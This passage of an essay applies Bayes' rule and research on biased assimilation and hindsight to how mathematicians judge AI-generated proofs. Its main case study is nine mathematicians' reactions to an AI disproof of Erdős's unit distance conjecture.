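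A and B could more easily disagree about how much evidence the afternoon's reading provides. Tao's complaint that AI has broken the link between good writing and good mathematics implies that wrong proofs now pass a casual reading more often. If 80% of them passed instead of 40%, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.19. A's confidence in the proof would then rise only from 5% to 6%, and B's from 60% to 64%. One could measure the pass rate by planting errors in proofs and counting how many the readers catch.

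Two readers can also honestly reach different verdicts on a proof because the decision to accept it depends on the harm a mistake would do, as well as on how likely the proof is to be correct. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, a review of the psychology of biased judgement, MacCoun (1998) gives a rule for how probable a claim must be before someone accepts it. The threshold is the harm of wrongly accepting the claim, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. A mathematician about to build two years of work on the theorem might think a false acceptance nine times as bad as a false rejection. The threshold is then 90%, so even B, at 78%, should not rely on the proof yet. Someone who says "I don't accept this yet" may therefore believe that the proof is probably right. But MacCoun points out that differences in these harms justify only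 different verdicts, not different opinions about how strongly the evidence supports the claim.

### Using the same doubt twice

Besides checking whether a proof is correct, people use proofs to judge the models, and bias most easily affects that second judgment.

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that the models are strong, meaning that 60% of their announced proofs are correct, and an 80% chance that they are weak, meaning that only 5% are. The sceptic then reads part of a new proof and finds no error. Assume that such a reading finds no error in 95% of correct proofs and 40% of incorrect ones. The chance of finding no error is then 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73 if the models are strong, and 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.4275 if they are weak. The likelihood ratio is about 1.71, so the sceptic's odds that the models are strong should rise from 0.25 to 0.43, a probability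 of about 30%.

Even after the clean reading, a sceptic with this view of the models should give the proof only a 31% chance of being correct, so it is fair to call it "probably wrong". But it is easy to go further and mistakenly count it as one more wrong AI proof. A proof known to be wrong would be evidence of weakness, because 40% of a strong model's proofs are wrong and 95% of a weak model's are. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.42, which would lower the sceptic's probability that the model is strong to about 10%.

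The sceptic found nothing wrong with the proof in an afternoon, yet halved their estimate of the models' strength. They used their prior twice, first to judge the proof, which was legitimate, and then again by treating that judgement as new evidence for the prior.

The right answer allows for the chance of being wrong about the proof. If the proof later turned out to be correct, the sceptic should move to 75%, and if it turned out to be wrong, to about 10%. Weighting these by the chances of the two outcomes, 31% and 69%, gives 30% again.

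Enthusiasts make the mirror-image error by rounding up.

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the models are strong, before reading | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that this proof is correct, after finding no error | 31% | 70% |
| Belief that the models are strong, by Bayes' rule | 30% | 87% |
| The same belief if the reader rounds the proof off | 10%, scoring a failure | 98%, scoring a success |

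The error compounds with each proof. After five such proofs, all unresolved and none with a visible error, the sceptic's confidence that the model is strong should have risen from 20% to 78%. A sceptic who counts each proof as a failure will instead have dropped to 0.3%, and will feel well informed because they have read five papers.

One sign of this mistake is that the sceptic ends up near 10% whatever they find in the paper. If they found an apparent error, Bayes' rule would take them to about 11%, and if they find none, they count the clean reading as a failure and fall to 10%. When someone reasons correctly, the estimates they might reach after reading, weighted by their chances, average out to the one they started with. From 20%, the sceptic has a 49% chance of finding no error, which should raise their estimate to 30%, and a 51% chance of finding one, which should lower it to 11%,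 for an average of 20%.

Both errors were easy to make with OpenAI's October release, which had 722 papers and few readers. A sceptic could count the several hundred unread papers as failures and an admirer of the company could count them as successes, but a paper should count as neither until somebody checks it.

### Experiments on students and scientists

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on this sort of reading in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One study compared neighbouring states, and the other compared murder rates before and after a change in the law. For half of the students, the first study supported deterrence and the second contradicted it, and for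 the rest it was the other way round.

The students rated how well the researchers had done each study on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the averages in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Supporters of the death penalty gave 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that didn't. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. When the comparison between states favoured deterrence, a supporter praised the "carefully selected group of states". When the same method gave the opposite result, another supporter found "too many flaws in the picking of the states". This is biased assimilation, which means judging evidence as stronger when it agrees with one's belief than when it doesn't.

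Lord and his colleagues also concluded that the same mixed evidence had driven the two sides further apart. After reading both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further towards the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further against it. That conclusion has not held up well. Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment in 2014 with 118 people online, and the ratings came out much as before. But everyone in the original experiment had seen the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence for and against people saw, both camps moved in the direction of the evidence they got. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 study, found that polarisation does occur after mixed evidence, but infrequently. MacCoun judged the evidence for biased assimilation strong but the evidence for polarisation weak.

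Guess and Coppock stress that a low rating for a piece of evidence doesn't mean that the person ignored it. A referee can call an AI proof ugly, padded and badly explained and still think that the models are better than they were last month. Complaints about quality are therefore weak evidence that mathematicians refuse to update. It would be better to ask them how strong they think the models are before and after they read a proof.

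Scientists' beliefs also affect how they judge evidence, though students might be easier to sway. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent specialists in behaviour modification a research manuscript in five versions, with identical methods but different results. The specialists rated the methods more highly when the results suited their own approach. They were also significantly more likely to notice an accidental typographical mistake in the manuscript if they disliked the results.

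In 1993 Jonathan Koehler tested the effect first with made-up issues and then with a real dispute. He gave graduate students in science weak or strong beliefs about the made-up issues, then showed them research reports of high or low quality. The students rated reports that agreed with their new beliefs more favourably, especially when those beliefs were strong. For the real dispute, he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics about a hypothetical telepathy experiment, which he described to some as well designed and to others as poorly designed, with either a positive or a negative result. About 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied.

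Parapsychologists and sceptics both gave better marks to studies whose results agreed with their own views. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blogger's account of the paper, notes that the tendency was somewhat greater among the sceptics. That difference was marginal, with only about 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replying, and it doesn't show that sceptics in general are more biased. It does suggest that being known as hard-headed does little to prevent this bias. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023) similarly reports that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced psychologists even more than undergraduates.

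Much of the effect seems to come from people putting more effort into scrutinizing arguments they disagree with. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them, and so judge them weaker. Mahoney's typographical mistake fits this pattern well, since the hostile reviewers correctly pointed it out and the friendly ones missed it.

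None of these experiments was about mathematical proofs, which leave less room for taste than a comparison of murder rates does. Supporters and opponents of a result can usually agree that a step fails once someone points it out. Biased reading is more likely when the evidence is ambiguous. MacCoun describes research in which jurors' sympathies influenced their verdicts mostly when the evidence was unclear. By analogy, we would expect little bias about whether a certified theorem is true, but a good deal about whether the proof is deep, whether the idea was already in the literature, and how much the human collaborator contributed.

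In a follow-up experiment published in 1984, Lord and his colleagues tested two ways to reduce this bias. Telling readers to try to be unbiased had no effect, but the bias disappeared when readers were told to ask how they would have judged the same study had it produced the opposite result. A mathematician could similarly ask how the same argument would have looked coming from a respected colleague, though this would be unnecessary if the author's identity were hidden.

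### When opinions can reasonably move apart

Philosophers and psychologists have objected that some of this behaviour is rational. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly separates good cases from bad ones with a story in which Socrates argues that people have immortal souls and his friend Cebes is sure that they don't. In one version, Cebes reasons that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false, and he stops there. In the other, his disbelief makes him check the argument with unusual care, and he finds a real ambiguity that a more sympathetic reader would have missed. Kelly calls the first Cebes a dogmatist and finds nothing wrong with the second one's conclusion. The second Cebes looked for a flaw because of his disbelief, but he rejects the argument because he found one.

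A referee who distrusts AI and finds that Lemma 4 fails is in the position of the second Cebes, and the company can't answer the objection by pointing to the referee's attitude. A referee who says only that there must be a gap is in the position of the first Cebes. Rejecting a proof without finding the error is sometimes justified. Kelly thinks Zeno of Elea's contemporaries were right to reject his arguments that motion is impossible before anybody could say what was wrong with them, and nobody needs to find the mistake in a chatbot's proof that 1 equals 2. But the rejection is only as justified as the reader's grounds for certainty, and lately it has not been safe to assume that a machine can't produce a given proof.

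Kelly also observes that the strength of evidence depends on which other explanations one has thought of. When Kevin Weil announced GPT-5's Erdős solutions, an enthusiast could attribute them to the model's ability and had no need to look for another explanation. Thomas Bloom already had one, that the model had found the solutions in old papers, so for him they were much weaker evidence of the model's ability. Bloom and the enthusiast could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data.

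A person who looks for alternative explanations only when a result is unwelcome will end up with a biased sample of them, even if each flaw they find is genuine. Kelly concludes that people who know about this tendency should be less confident of any belief that has probably benefited from it. By that standard, a sceptic who has collected many AI blunders should ask how much time they spent looking for equally good explanations of the failures, such as a careless prompt or a cheap version of the model. An enthusiast who has collected successes should ask how hard they looked for other explanations of those.

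The mathematical side of the defence comes from a psychology paper, *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014). In its example, two spectators glance at an unfinished game of chess between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob believes Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. Seeing the same position has moved their beliefs further apart, although both have followed Bayes' rule.

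The same reasoning can apply to the death-penalty experiment. Suppose a supporter thinks that most experts oppose the death penalty, and that experts' studies tend to follow their opinions when those opinions are mistaken. The supporter would then expect hostile studies even if the penalty works, so a hostile study is weak evidence against it, while a favourable one is strong evidence for it. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, seeing one study on each side raises this supporter's confidence that the penalty works from 80% to about 88%, and lowers the confidence of an opponent with the opposite assumptions from 20% to about 12%. Jern and colleagues don't say that the Stanford students thought this way, only that the original data can't rule it out.

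They then tested whether real people behave like this. They asked 417 people online to choose a diagnosis from four diseases, which fell into two classes, and gave them a chart of how common each disease was. Participants then received two contradictory test results. For some, one result named a common disease in the class they already favoured, and the other named a rare disease in the other class. They had good reason to dismiss the second result and become surer. For others, the result in the favoured class named the rare disease, which was a reason to become less sure. A control group learned only that the tests pointed to different classes.

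When the experimenters reminded people that the two tests could not both be right, 43% of the first group became more certain, compared with 22% of the controls. In the second group, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% of the controls. Many people did not follow Bayes' rule, and without the reminder the most common response in the first group was to become less certain. But the reminder shifted the proportions in the direction Bayes' rule implies, which blind attachment to a first opinion would not explain.

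None of this justifies the sceptic's drop from 20% to 10%. Jern and colleagues prove that two people must move in the same direction if they agree on how the claim produces the evidence and if anything else that affects the evidence does so only through the claim. The sceptic's case fits these conditions, because a model's strength affects whether its proof is correct, which affects whether a reader finds an error. Anyone who accepts the stated rates should think better of the models after a reader finds no error, whatever their prior.

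The sceptic would have to name some further factor to justify moving the other way. This could be how a company reports its results. OpenAI's August release, for example, came with formal proofs but no count of failures. A reader who believes that the company publishes its success rate whenever the rate is good will see the omission as a bad sign, possibly bad enough to outweigh the proofs. If the reader instead believes that the company always keeps such figures secret, they will ignore the omission and count the proofs in the model's favour.

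They disagree about something they can check. In October OpenAI gave the number of problems tried, which counts somewhat against the first reader's view, unless OpenAI thought one success in eleven was a good result.

Kelly's essay suggests another way to tell the cases apart. If two people have the same evidence, the order in which they saw it should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe. Bayes' rule meets this condition because multiplication gives the same answer in any order, but using the prior twice violates it. For example, the earlier reader who starts at 20% might also see a second proof, which Lean has certified.

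- Certified proof first: the reader rises to 75% and now thinks well of the models. The unresolved proof looks probably right, so they score it as a success and end at 97%.
- Unresolved proof first: they score it as a failure and fall to 10%. The certified proof then brings them up to only 56%.

Bayes' rule gives 84% in either order. If a person's opinion of AI would be very different had they read the same papers in another order, they have treated an early impression as evidence.

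### Expecting machines to find hard what people find hard

All these calculations need a likelihood ratio. For a human mathematician, people can estimate it with a good rule of thumb: someone who can solve differential equations can surely add fractions. One failure on an easy problem therefore counts heavily against a person, and one success on a hard problem counts heavily in their favour.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, tested whether people apply this rule to machines. They gave 414 mathematics questions from an international school test to people online to measure how hard people found each one. They gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for the people. But ChatGPT was about as likely to fail a question people found easy as one they found hard.

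In the main experiment, 911 people estimated how ChatGPT would do on particular questions, and 222 others estimated how a randomly chosen person would do. The first group's average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. But they expected it to do much better on questions people find easy, so they overrated it on those and underrated it on the hard ones. Their estimates explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's performance, while the other group's explained 39% of the variation in people's.

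Dreyfuss and Raux then showed each participant one real success or failure on another question. Those who saw ChatGPT fail an easy question lowered their estimates more than those who saw it fail a hard one, just as they would have for a person. A success on a hard question raised estimates more than a success on an easy one, and this effect seemed stronger. People inferred too much both from ChatGPT's successes on hard questions and from its failures on easy ones.

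An invented example illustrates how much the wrong rule can matter. A good pupil answers 98% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, while a poor pupil answers 80% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones correctly. A strong machine gets 90% of questions right and a weak one 70%, whatever the difficulty. An observer starts with a 50% belief that the pupil is good, or that the machine is strong, and then sees a single answer.

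| One answer observed | Chance that the pupil is good | Chance that the machine is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 9% | 25% |
| Fails a hard question | 40% | 25% |
| Passes an easy question | 55% | 56% |
| Passes a hard question | 80% | 56% |

If someone judges a model as they would a student, their confidence in its strength will fall to 9% after it fails an easy problem, though the failure justifies a fall only to 25%. After it solves a hard problem, their confidence will jump to 80%, though the success justifies only 56%. The writer who panicked over o3's FrontierMath score and was later reassured by o3-mini's failures seems to have overreacted in both ways.

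Related studies found similar projections. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI agent's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make for a user. Their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

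At the level of research, how hard a problem is for people does predict to some extent how hard it is for AI. Claude Fable, for example, gets most of FrontierMath's Tier 4 right, while AI alone has solved only a few of Epoch AI's open problems. Dreyfuss and Raux used school-level questions, and they don't claim that human difficulty is useless as a guide to AI in general. They accept that applying a familiar rule to something unfamiliar can be sensible, especially as the models learn from human writing. Human difficulty seems to be least reliable as a guide to elementary slips, which are also the failures people most like to share.

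The economists also modeled how such beliefs would affect a firm choosing between a worker and an AI system for an easy task and a hard one. In the model, the firm adopts AI too late because it expects AI to have a single level of ability across both tasks. Once it adopts AI, it uses it for both, even when it would earn the most by leaving one to the worker, who does it better. A mathematician who refuses to use a model for proofs and later stops checking what it writes would be following the same pattern.

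### Opinions formed on older models

Reader A's 5% also needs a basis. Suppose A checked twenty proofs by a current chatbot in 2025 and found one correct. That result reasonably supports 5% if the next proof comes from the same chatbot. Using 5% for a new model assumes that nothing important has changed.

If A instead gave even odds that the new model was at the 60% level, the prior would be 32.5%, and A's estimate after the clean afternoon would be 53% rather than 11%. A could get every later step right and still end up with far too low an estimate because of that one assumption. Enthusiasts can err in the other direction by assuming that each new model must be a big improvement. The record of the previous few models is the obvious guide, and a person who has always been surprised in the same direction has reason to doubt their starting estimate.

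Emily Riehl's test of the 2025 models in her own field was good evidence about those models, but it became weaker evidence about their successors with each release. It is easy to keep holding an opinion after forgetting which system it was based on. A trial like Abhishek Saha's, which takes only a day, can check whether the opinion still holds.

Experience alone may not correct such opinions quickly. Dreyfuss and Raux point to other experiments in which people with a mistaken model of a situation learned surprisingly slowly until somebody helped them. Kelly thinks people often adopt controversial beliefs early, on thin grounds, and keep them for years while their reasons change. Somebody who decided that language models were useless because they got arithmetic wrong may now hold nearly the same opinion because the models don't build theories. The new reason may be good, and it deserves an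 answer on its merits. But the person already held the conclusion when they found it, so on Kelly's advice they should be a little less sure of the conclusion than the new reason makes them feel.

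## One result read by nine mathematicians: the unit distance problem

In May 2026 nine mathematicians checked an AI proof that refuted Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. They published a simplified version of the argument, with a personal reflection from each of them, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They all accepted that the proof was correct, but differed in what they had known about the problem beforehand and in how much they thought the disproof showed about AI.

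### Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat plane. Nine points in a line at unit intervals give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three unit grid gives 12. In general, a line gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n when n is large.

In 1946 Erdős did better by making the grid finer, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains. If neighbouring points are one-fifth of a unit apart, a point three steps across and four steps up is exactly one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edges then has 12 partners at distance 1 instead of four. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16 partners, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

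Good choices come from multiplying primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13, 17 and 29. Five alone gives eight partners, 5 × 13 gives 16, 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32, and each new prime doubles the number again. But it also makes the grid finer, so covering the same area takes more points. The first doubling takes 13 times as many points, the next 17 times and the next 29 times, and the factor keeps growing. Erdős's grids therefore have about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. Because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1.

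Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better. For any exponent above 1, even 1.001, the largest possible number of pairs should be less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. Nobody could prove this, and the best proven upper bound, from 1984, grows like n^(4/3). Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

### How the model beat the grid

Each time the number of partners per point doubles, the number of points is multiplied by some factor. To refute the conjecture, a construction has to keep that factor from rising. Suppose it were always 1,000. After ten doublings there would be 10³⁰ points with 1,024 partners each, and the number of pairs would grow like n^1.1 indefinitely.

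The OpenAI model kept this penalty constant by using number fields. A number field is a number system made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions, and its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. The numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions and i is the square root of −1, form a field of degree 2. The points of Erdős's grid are the ones with whole-number a and b, scaled down. In this system 5 is no longer prime, since it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies exactly one unit from zero and is the same "three across, four up" partner as before.

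In a field of higher degree, one ordinary prime can split into many more factors. Erdős had used larger and larger primes in a fixed field, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger fields.

1. Take an endless sequence of fields of growing degree in which certain small primes split into as many factors as the degree allows. A theory that Golod and Shafarevich developed in the 1960s supplies such fields, and it stops their whole numbers from spreading out too thinly as the degree rises.
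2. The factors come in mirror-image pairs. Choose one from each pair and multiply them together. Every extra pair doubles the number of possible products.
3. Some of these products do not correspond to an actual number in the field. Sort them into classes, so that dividing one product by another in the same class always gives an actual number. There are few enough classes that at least one must contain an enormous number of products.
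4. Divide each number found this way by its mirror image. The result always has length 1, as it did for (2 + i)/(2 − i).
5. Lay out the field's whole numbers, suitably scaled, as a grid in a space of many dimensions. Keep the ones inside a bounded region and project them onto the plane. Two points land exactly one unit apart whenever they differ by one of the numbers from step 4.

The number of points and the number of partners per point both grow exponentially with the degree, so the exponent settles at a fixed value above 1. In the nine mathematicians' simplified version, which needs only the prime 101, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The excess over 1 is tiny, but it is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, then tightened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014. At that exponent, the number of pairs per point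 grows by about 1% each time n doubles.

OpenAI (2026) had tried a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used Codex to improve the writing. OpenAI later ran its models on the problem again with various computing budgets. Understanding AI reports that even with the largest budget, the model succeeded only about half the time.

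### Gowers's evening and the morning after

Less than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Timothy Gowers described a "fairly large revision" of his opinion of AI in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026). The revision came after that model produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical help from him.

He heard about the unit distance result from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck in a video call, and mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent that evening "adjusting my world view", because if AI could find a proof like that, it might be all over for mathematicians very soon. The next morning he and the other authors received an email about the result, and he realised that the model had disproved the conjecture, which was "a big relief".

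Gowers then wondered why he should feel relieved, since either way AI had solved a famous problem by itself. He compared the problem with a sister problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have between them. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had almost completely solved that one with tools that were new to the field and that mathematicians later used to solve many other problems. Those tools didn't settle the unit distance conjecture, so a proof seemed to require another major idea, and Gowers found the thought of a machine having major ideas disturbing. But he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, without deep insight. He added that he wasn't claiming this had happened.

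A model without deep insight is more likely to find a surprising counterexample than a surprising proof, so the counterexample is weaker evidence of insight. Gowers was right about that, and he formed the view before he had seen the construction, so it can't have been hindsight about the details. But the email could reassure him only so much, because the conjecture is false and even a model with all the insight of Guth and Katz could only have disproved it. The email removed his reason for thinking that AI could produce a proof of that depth, but it gave him no reason to think that AI couldn't. It was reasonable for him to return to what he had believed before the call, and then raise his estimate again to account for the disproof.

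He did raise it. If a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* and the journal had asked him for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. He thought no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

### Measuring difficulty by hints

Gowers also wanted to measure how hard the disproof was. His research group at Cambridge had been discussing an idea he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. By analogy, the difficulty of a proof is the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it.

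A proof can use results that experts already know without proving them again, which makes a large difference here. Kevin Buzzard points out in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that the disproof rests on a profound theorem of number theory whose own proof takes more than 100 pages. A number theorist can cite that theorem.

A short hint helps an expert little, because the expert could instead try every possible hint of that length. There are 1,024 possible 10-bit hints, which a patient person might get through, but about a trillion 40-bit ones. Gowers therefore suggests measuring difficulty by something like 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time needed to finish the proof with them.

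Gowers also corrects for how surprising a hint is. "Look for a counterexample" needs only one bit, since the alternative is "look for a proof". But he had thought about the problem a little, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. If he had given it, say, a 5% chance of being false, the hint would have been worth log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits.

After that hint, an expert would need a nudge to generalise Erdős's grid to other number systems. Gowers asked Will Sawin what hint would help next, and Sawin suggested trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded in size. He thought this would allow substantial progress but probably wouldn't turn the rest into an exercise. It seemed to Gowers that the full list of hints would still be fairly short, and he guessed that Guth and Katz's proof would have needed a much longer one. He admitted that he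 was "speculating wildly".

There is some evidence for the first part. Soon after the announcement, according to Understanding AI, Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan found that GPT-5.5, which was generally available, could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. This is consistent with the necessary hints being short, although Ma tested a model rather than a human expert. Testing it on people would require giving the hints one at a time to number theorists who hadn't heard the news.

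A short hint also doesn't mean the proof was easy to find. The person who writes the hint knows the answer and has already discarded the hints that don't help. Before May, nobody knew that three short hints would be enough to find most of the proof, or even that there was a counterexample to look for.

### What looked easy afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a result as easier or more predictable once it is known. All nine mathematicians wrote after reading the solution, so any of them could have been prone to it, but some had left a record of what they thought or did before they read it.

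| Mathematician | Earlier contact with the problem | View of the disproof |
|---|---|---|
| Noga Alon | Had heard Erdős lecture on it many times | Outstanding and surprising |
| Thomas Bloom | Ran the Erdős problems website | Surprising, but less so as he learned the details |
| Timothy Gowers | Had thought about proving it | A milestone that probably needed only short hints |
| Daniel Litt | Knew the statement but little of the history | Clever, natural and exciting in itself |
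| Will Sawin | None mentioned | The obvious approach gives no sign that it could work |
| Arul Shankar | None | A very "human" proof, but extremely ingenious |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Had briefly looked for a counterexample | Would accept it for any journal |
| Victor Wang | Had heard lectures on it | Shows the power of using fields of growing degree |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | None | Beautiful, but the right team would have found it |

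On 16 April, Bloom put the conjecture in a list of the top ten Erdős problems. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* quotes him explaining that he made the list because some mathematicians had become dismissive of all Erdős problems after seeing AI solve a few simple ones. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

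His surprise was "dampened slightly" when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and further when he learned that it generalised Erdős's grid. The first reduction is justified for the same reason as Gowers's relief. The second is more doubtful, because nearly every solution resembles something older once one knows where to look. Bloom himself called the generalisation natural only "with the benefit of hindsight", and highly non-trivial even then.

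He also explained how people could have missed it. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture even though Erdős believed it, think other number fields were worth exploring at length, and know enough class field theory to recognise that existing theorems would complete the proof. If one good mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. A solution that was very unlikely to be found can therefore look natural to someone who has been told all four things.

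Tsimerman came close to being that person. At the suggestion of a colleague, Boris Alexeev, he had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. He had too many things to decide at once, such as how large to make the primes and the region, and how much splitting to require. He made no progress. He later warned that it is "always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious".

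Of the remarks about how hard the problem was for people, Tsimerman's is the least open to hindsight, because he tried the problem and failed before anyone knew the answer. He worked on it only briefly, though, so his failure doesn't show that a longer attempt would have been hopeless. Sawin gave a mathematical reason why even a longer attempt might have gone nowhere. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and take larger and larger regions of it. This gives the growth rate Erdős found for every choice of field, so there is no sign that a bigger field would help. Anyone can check this calculation, and the result doesn't depend on whether they think the solution was obvious.

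Wood took nearly the opposite view. She believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise, assembled a month earlier to look for a counterexample, would have found one if it had spent as long on the search as they later spent on the AI's solution. She may be right, but that group would have started with the two most valuable hints, that the conjecture was worth trying to disprove and that number theorists should try. She acknowledged that without the AI's proof nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she concluded that mathematicians should perhaps spend more time playing devil's advocate.

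An experiment could measure how much hindsight there is in opinions like Wood's. It would use problems whose solutions exist but are still secret, as First Proof did. One group of experts would see only the problems, another would also see the solutions, and both would estimate how long a good team would need to solve them. If the second group's estimates were much shorter, the difference would be hindsight. Real teams could then attempt the problems to test which group's estimates were closer.

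Wood also warned that the disproof doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI measured how often its models solved this problem, but its announcement did not say how many other problems in the collection they had failed to solve. Still, a model solved this one in half its attempts at the largest budget, so the result was not a fluke that would take a thousand attempts to repeat.

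Litt told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in landing on one of the cases where experts had tried and missed something. He thought famous problems with short, clever solutions had historically been rare. They might exist because everyone working on a problem shares a mistaken belief about the answer, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. He guessed that such cases would turn out to be less rare than they had seemed.

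That forecast held up within weeks. In July Claude Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture, and The Algorithmic Bridge adds two more disproofs announced that month, of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and a 153-year-old conjecture of Maxwell's. If a machine keeps succeeding in this way on famous problems, its success starts to look less like luck and more like an ability to find solutions people have missed.

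Alon and Shankar had fewer reservations. Alon thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and that AI had done what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do. Those failed attempts, made long before May, are evidence that the problem was hard. But most of those researchers were trying to prove the conjecture, so their failure is weaker evidence that it was hard to disprove.

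Shankar studied the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces on the way to an answer. The model spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. It went through ideas from many areas quickly and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. He had never encountered the problem before, so he had no old opinion to defend, and he was describing the search as well as its result. But he was working from an edited version of the chain of thought. Scientific American reports that no outside expert had seen the original.

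Shankar suggested that the model had some combination of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, and a predisposition towards constructions. These would have looked the same on the unit distance problem, because the conjecture was false. On a true conjecture, a model with good intuition would soon turn to looking for a proof, while one that was merely predisposed towards constructions would keep looking for a counterexample that doesn't exist. OpenAI could test this by running the model on a mixture of true and false statements with unpublished answers, and recording how it divides its effort between proofs and counterexamples.

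### Gowers's August essay

The question of counterexamples became more pressing on 1 August, when OpenAI published its ten results. One was the first "non-sofic" group, a structure that algebraists had sought for years. Another was a lower bound on multicolour Ramsey numbers. Suppose every pair of people in a set is linked by one of k colours. The model showed that the largest set in which no three people are all linked by the same colour grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

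Eleven days later Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, asked whether language models are especially good at finding counterexamples. He observed that nearly all the most famous problems they had solved were of that kind, though the models could also prove difficult theorems. The difficulty was defining a counterexample, since logical form alone doesn't settle it. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, which means that some number exists beyond which this always holds, yet nobody would say that he had found an example. Gluskin's 1981 result, that in every dimension there are two geometric spaces of very different shape, has much the same logical form, and everybody would call it an example.

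Gowers decided that mathematicians call something a counterexample when it refutes a statement they had good reason to believe. By that standard, the unit distance construction is clearly a counterexample, but the non-sofic group is not, because few experts had strongly believed that no such group existed. The Ramsey result was a counterexample for people who expected exponential growth. For Gowers it was just an example, because he had once worked on the problem in what turned out to be the right direction. The same theorem can therefore surprise some readers more than others, depending on what they believed.

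He doubted that the models have a special talent for statements about existence, since almost any proof involves looking for something that exists, such as a useful intermediate property. He suggested instead that the models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and make many failed attempts, which suits certain ways of finding examples, such as trying all the standard ones or choosing one at random. They seemed to lack a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it would often report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but no longer did after it had happened five times without obvious progress.

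Simple arithmetic shows why a nose for promising steps might matter. If each step has ten options and the solution is 12 steps deep, there are a trillion paths to search. Someone who can rule out all but two options at each step has only 4,096 paths to search. A machine that searches every path could make up the difference by being about 240 million times faster. If the solution were 24 steps deep, the machine would have to be about 60 million billion times faster.

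Terence Tao had drawn a similar contrast in June, between climbing and jumping. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him comparing human experts to mountaineers who patiently scout the terrain.

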